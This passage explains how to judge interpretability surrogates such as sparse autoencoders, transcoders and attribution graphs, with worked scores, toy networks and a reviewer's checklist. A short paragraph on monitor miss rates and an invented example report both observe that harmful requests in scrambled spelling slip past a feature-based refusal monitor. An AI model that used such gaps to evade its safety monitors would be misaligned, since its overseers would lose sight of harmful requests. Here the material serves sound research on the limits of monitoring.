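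Values of d as low as 8% are plausible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data made from known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but the best type recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The features they recovered were the most strongly active ones. Real networks may differ, but these SAEs missed the kind of feature that a seldom active mechanism would produce. To estimate d for a real surrogate, one could train known behaviours into copies of the network, train a surrogate on each copy, and count how often the surrogate has a matching feature.

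Attribution graphs make absence claims harder still, because by default they show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph for that prompt leaves them out. The team found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

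If a monitor misses nothing in n independent prompts, its miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 300 prompts without a miss, it could still be missing 1% of cases. The bound covers only the kinds of prompt tested, and someone trying to evade the monitor will choose others, such as requests in scrambled spelling.

### What an exact match on one prompt proves

A local replacement model gives exactly the original network's output, and this proves nothing about the surrogate. At each layer, the researcher adds the missing error to the transcoder's output ŷ:

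ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y,

where y is the original MLP's output. The equation holds for any ŷ. A transcoder that always output zero would also match perfectly, and its graph would contain no features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only on the given input, because each error term is specific to that input.

It helps to know how much of the graph depends on error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues measure with two scores. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the edges coming into each node so that they sum to 1. An edge of 0.3 then means that 30% of a node's input comes from that source, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths that pass only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's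 input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the output gets 80% of its input from feature F2, F2 gets 70% from feature F1, and F1 gets 75% from the prompt. Error nodes supply the rest. Then

replacement = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42.

For completeness, the output has weight 1, F2 has weight 0.8, and F1 has weight 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56:

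completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.8 + 0.56) = 0.75.

Completeness gives credit for each step separately, while the replacement score falls with every extra step.

On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with their largest CLT, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with PLTs. Error nodes therefore supplied 39% of the influence on the output with the CLT and 63% with the PLTs, although their share of the input at a typical step was almost the same (20% and 22%).

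The CLT probably has the better replacement score mainly because its explanation has fewer steps. On the capital cities prompt, the average path length is 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. If each step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. This calculation is rough, partly because the path lengths come from a different prompt. Having fewer steps is an advantage only if the original network takes equally few.

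Several other choices affect the two scores:

- **Pruning.** Researchers usually cut a graph down to make it readable, and the nodes they remove count as errors. For one graph, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.
- **Prompt length.** *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, for reasons that aren't yet clear. Slices should therefore have prompts of similar length.
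- **Number of features.** Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph built from all of a network's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, because it has no errors. The score means little without the number of active features beside it.
- **Attention.** Both scores take the frozen attention patterns as given, so neither score counts the steps that freezing hides.

### Whether the errors carry information the task needs

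Error nodes are harmless if they contain noise. If they contain information that the task uses, the graph picks up the explanation partway through.

A researcher can test this with two prompts that differ only in the relevant fact, such as "The girl that the assistants hate" and "The girls that the assistants hate". The researcher runs the network on the first prompt but inserts the SAE errors from the second. If the network shifts towards the plural verb, the errors contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural. In the agreement study on Gemma 2 2B, swapping errors shifted the network towards the other verb.

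The same researchers then replaced the residual-stream errors at the prompt's last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. The circuit's score fell to 0.13. Restoring 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised the score to about 0.8. The earlier errors therefore mattered largely because the network computed those features from them. In an attribution graph, such features would appear to have no upstream cause.

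Part of the damage could also come from later layers receiving unfamiliar activations once the errors are removed, which they may process badly. The swap test is evidence against this being the whole explanation, since unfamiliarity alone wouldn't be expected to favour the plural. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits the error into two parts. Swapping them separately would be informative, because the part that is a linear function of the activation seems more likely to contain features the SAE hasn't learned.

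Errors also change when a researcher intervenes on a feature, so predictions that hold them fixed become less accurate. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. These SAEs score every feature and keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, 16 per token in Pythia-70M. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active. On one pair of layers, its predictions of the next layer's features had a median error of 0.74, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li's alternative adds the predicted changes and then selects the features again, which reduced the error to 0.12.

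The new graph predicted features better than the standard graph but predicted the network's behaviour worse. On subject–verb agreement, Li wrote each graph's predicted features back into the network, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and compared the resulting change in preference between the two verb forms with the true change. The predictions were off by an average of 0.285 logits for the new graph and 0.146 for the standard graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. Features that switch on or off exaggerate the change in the activation, typically by a factor of 1.25 to 1.72. In the real network, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess.

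The problem was much smaller for an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score, where features turn on and off gradually instead of abruptly. Still, for any SAE, the safest way to learn what an intervention does is to rerun the original network, which was also faster than Li's method at the usual number of interventions.

### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a surrogate that is perfect on every slice and still wrong about the mechanism. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its algorithm. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer checks the two pairs:

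e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. Each pair that differs adds 1 to the sum, so i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reconstructed both layers perfectly. But none of its second-layer features was ever active, and eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final result directly. The other four each activated when one of the pairs did not differ. A graph from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, yet the original network can't produce the answer without its second-layer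 neuron. A PLT trained on the same data learned second-layer features that read e, f, g and h.

No breakdown of the error would have found the problem, because the 16 inputs are the whole domain and the error is zero on all of them. Testing inputs outside the domain, such as 0.5, might expose it, but might not, since two different algorithms can give the same output on every input.

The training objective favours this kind of shortcut because it penalises active features, but an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated output vectors. Four output vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4.

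CLTs trained on real language models show signs of the same bias. A CLT trained on GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while comparably trained PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas the PLT features' contribution was spread about evenly across layers. The replacement score can't detect this problem and may even be higher because of it, since skipping a step shortens the path.

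The study's main example from a real model is the MIT License, a software licence that appears in a vast number of code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests that the prediction comes largely from general grammar, with a correction from memorisation. The CLT graph lacks the present-tense group, and its features that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. In this graph, the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

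Interventions favour the PLT explanation. The researchers wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and the present-tense features were active at the expected place in 11 of them and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features made the network predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the real licence, and shifted its predictions towards words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing" in a made-up one. The network therefore seems to have a general present-tense feature that the CLT lacks.

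Steering the feature is weaker evidence that the network normally uses it to complete the licence, because pushing an activation in a direction that means "present tense" could change the verb even if the network usually retrieves the word from memory. The CLT could be accurate for this passage, and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLT. The toy network shows that CLTs can skip steps, but the licence example only suggests that the CLT skipped one there.

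In an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers said that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the simplest, and that they could not explain why. They gave no figures. If this holds up, memorised text needs to be measured separately, and the first check on the licence example would be to compare the KL of both surrogates on the licence's tokens.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found related evidence in two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the network's own computation.

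### Testing the mechanism

PLTs can also learn steps that the original model doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. On random data they learned this correctly. Olah then made one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The original layer processes this point like any other, but the transcoder learned a single feature that detects it and outputs the correct answer, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

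The transcoder can reconstruct the repeated point well, so it would look faithful on a slice made of that point, but a small change to the input exposes the problem. Suppose the new feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions. At the repeated point this is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.5, the original layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

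Comparing Jacobians tests all such small changes at once. Olah found that adding the mismatch between the two Jacobians to the training objective removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. A perfect match may not be desirable, because a neuron that helps represent several concepts adds small terms to the Jacobian that are unrelated to the concept being studied.

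Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the similarity between the Jacobians of a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and the original MLP. At layer 22 it was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copied a single neuron of the original network. The remaining features, which are more common in the dictionary, reached about 0.05 by themselves. Many of them also changed when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, so a conclusion that depends on such features should at least hold after a second training run.

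The Jacobian covers only one layer and small changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested larger effects by perturbing the same activation in the original network and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A claim that one feature affects another in the next layer is therefore much better supported than a claim about a chain across ten layers.

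Graphs still predict the effects of interventions fairly well overall. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original network.

A successful intervention can be weaker evidence than it looks. If a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C, then suppressing A will almost always reduce B, because the method computes that link directly from the weights. The effects on C and on the output are the informative results. Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse a feature's sign and scale it to several times its original strength before the answer changed. The report should state the strength of the intervention, since an effect that appears only at minus five times the normal value is weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour.

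*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a good case for interventions. An explanation built from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of that replacement, but the effect of an intervention shows up in the original network. When researchers replaced a Texas feature with a California one, the original network output "Sacramento". A surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

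Another useful test is to replace only some of the target network's layers with the surrogate's, as Hu and colleagues did. When they removed one term from the surrogate's training objective, activation error stayed low but KL divergence rose substantially in these mixed networks, so measuring activation error alone would not have revealed the problem.

### How much disagreement is acceptable

Some researchers doubt that every difference between the surrogate and the original model needs explaining, since the original's preference between two unlikely words may be an accident of training. KL divergence already gives such words little weight, but which differences count as noise depends on the claim. For example, researchers studying why a model is confidently wrong need a surrogate that makes the same mistakes.

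It makes sense to decide in advance how large a discrepancy the conclusion can tolerate. For example, a researcher might claim that a group of features raises the logit difference between two answers by 2.0. If the surrogate's logit difference is off by 0.2 on the slice being studied, the claim holds up even if the whole discrepancy counts against it. A discrepancy of 1.8 could account for most of the claimed effect, which casts doubt on the claim even if the discrepancy is attributed to noise.

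Someone who only wants to predict outputs can reasonably ignore unfaithful steps unless they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and output scores on the right slices are enough to check for that. Questions about the steps themselves, such as whether a network works through a sum or recalls the answer, also require checking that the steps are faithful.

A critic can always find a slice on which an imperfect surrogate fails, for example by selecting the 100 tokens with the highest KL. A failing slice should therefore count against a conclusion only if the critic shows that the claim covers those inputs, that the gap persists on new documents chosen by the same rule, and that the gap is large enough to change the conclusion.

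The conditions also guard against researchers picking only slices where the surrogate scores well, provided they choose the slices based on the claim, before anyone sees the scores. When the surrogate fails on a slice, the right response is often to narrow the claim rather than replace the surrogate. For example, "the network refuses harmful requests by this route" may become "the network refuses harmful requests in plain English by this route", which may still be useful.

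### An example report

Suppose a team studies why a chat model refuses harmful requests, using one transcoder per layer. All the numbers here are invented. The team makes three claims:

1. A group of "harmful request" features causes most refusals in English.
2. The same features cause most refusals in French.
3. A monitor that watches these features will detect harmful requests however people write them.

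The team chose four slices before scoring, each with 400 independently written prompts. The full replacement model replaced every MLP at every token, used no error terms and recomputed attention. Replacement scores come from unpruned graphs of the local replacement model. For the last column, the team set the features to zero in the original network.

| | Harmful, English | Harmless, English | Harmful, French | Harmful, scrambled spelling |
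|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at the first reply token, with 95% interval | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.12 |
| Refusals, original | 96% | 3% | 95% | 88% |
| Refusals, replacement model | 94% | 4% | 71% | 35% |
| Median replacement score | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Prompts on which the features are active | 99% | 2% | 70% | 21% |
| Refusals, original with the features at zero | 18% | 2% | 52% | 83% |

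The evidence supports the first claim. The surrogate is as faithful on harmful English requests as on harmless ones, and switching off the features in the original network cuts refusals from 96% to 18%.

The second claim is too strong. Switching off the features in French cuts refusals from 95% to 52%, so they contribute to refusal, but more than half of the refusals remain. The surrogate also reproduces fewer of the refusals in French, and its graphs depend more on error nodes. The missing causes could be French features that the transcoders never learned, so the team should train the transcoders on French text before concluding anything about how refusal works in French.

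The third claim fails. The network refuses 88% of the scrambled requests, but the features are active on only 21% of them, and switching them off hardly changes the refusal rate. The network must recognise most of these requests in some other way, and a replacement score of 0.08 means the graphs can't show how. This is by far the largest gap in the table, but it doesn't undermine the first claim.

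### A checklist for judging a report

- **Claim.** Is it clear which inputs the conclusion covers? If it says "the model", look for evidence beyond one language or format.
- **Slices.** Did the researchers choose them from the claim before scoring, and do they list the ones they dropped? The set should include altered prompts on which the right answer changes.
- **Size.** How many independent documents or prompts are in each slice, and how wide are the intervals?
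- **Type of run.** Did the test add error terms back or freeze attention? With both, an exact match is guaranteed.
- **Graph scores.** Do the replacement and completeness scores come from the prompts under discussion, before or after pruning, and with how many active features?
- **Errors.** Do error nodes lie on the path that the explanation relies on? If so, did anyone swap them between paired prompts?
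- **Interventions.** Did the researchers test the steps in the original network, at what strength, and beyond the first link in the chain?
- **Second surrogate.** Does the explanation survive retraining from a different random start? For a CLT, does a PLT give the same steps?
- **Absence.** If the conclusion is that the network lacks something, what is the evidence that the surrogate would have shown it?
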